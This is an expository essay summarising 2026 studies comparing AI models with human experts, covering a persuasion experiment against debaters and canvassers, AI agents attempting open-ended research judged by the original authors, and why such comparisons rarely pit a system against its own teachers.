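The most careful comparison of AI with human experts in 2026 concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the effect of a chat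 about a neutral subject.

The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information. The human persuaders could win money, with a top prize of £1,000 for every group except the randomly recruited one. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

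| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans (points) | Lead of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

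In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence on average. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised them by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, human and AI, persuasiveness correlated closely with the number of claims, and more closely than with the number of *accurate* claims.

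At equal speed, then, the AI only matched debaters who had prepared for about 16 hours. The rest of its lead came from writing more. That is a real advantage, since nobody can type 294 words in a second, but it doesn't require better judgement about what to say. A faithful copy of a good debater, typing at this speed, might have had some of the same advantage.

Several conditions also favoured the AI, since the conversations were in writing, between strangers, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither side's effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

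The researchers came from universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and registered their plans before collecting data. They have published their data and code, though most of the transcripts remain private. The study compared finished models only with people, so it can't show how much the models learned from human text and how much from rewards.

### Research with and without an answer key

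A computer can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but open-ended research has no known answer to check against. Researchers have to judge what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of judgement. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet published, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

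They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no signal could work. The agents had done all the engineering, including reading the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Most researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

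The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When their own AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in nearly all the same ways.

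Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers may also have been biased, because they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. But the AI reviewers, which had not spent months on answers of their own, raised many of the same objections, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance.

Other AI-written papers have passed peer review, including one of three submitted to a conference workshop in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, since developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewing is also unreliable. When one conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

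This result differs sharply from that of Wen and colleagues, whose agents far outscored two researchers but could check their score as often as they liked. The agents in the later study had no such score, only reviews, which they handled badly. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the models used, but together they suggest that agents surpass researchers more easily when they can reliably check their progress.

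Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that developers might train agents on that signal if AI reviewers could provide it, but they point out that both papers were bad. Reviewers who rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

### Comparing a system with its own teachers

None of these studies compared a system with the people it learned from. AlphaGo learned from players on KGS but played its match against Fan Hui. This hardly matters for Go, because a program that beats the strongest professionals would also beat the amateurs in its data. AlphaStar's training games were anonymous, but a program above 99.8% of ranked players is probably better than nearly everyone who played in them.

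The difference matters more with language models. A model that beats a debater on housing policy may be drawing on the combined knowledge of the many people who have written about it. Such a win shows that the model can surpass one expert, but not that it would have done so if trained on that expert alone.

The systems don't test the matching guarantee either, because they had no list of possible worlds that included the true one and no operator to take over when they were uncertain. AlphaGo Zero needed neither, because it knew the rules of Go exactly and could start again after every loss. It lost 4.9 million games to itself in its first three days of training, but an agent running a power station could not learn by failing and starting again.

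Brown and colleagues came closer to a direct test with D-REX, but the operators it learned from were programs. The same test with a human operator would train an agent on one person's games and a reward for winning, then have it play that person.
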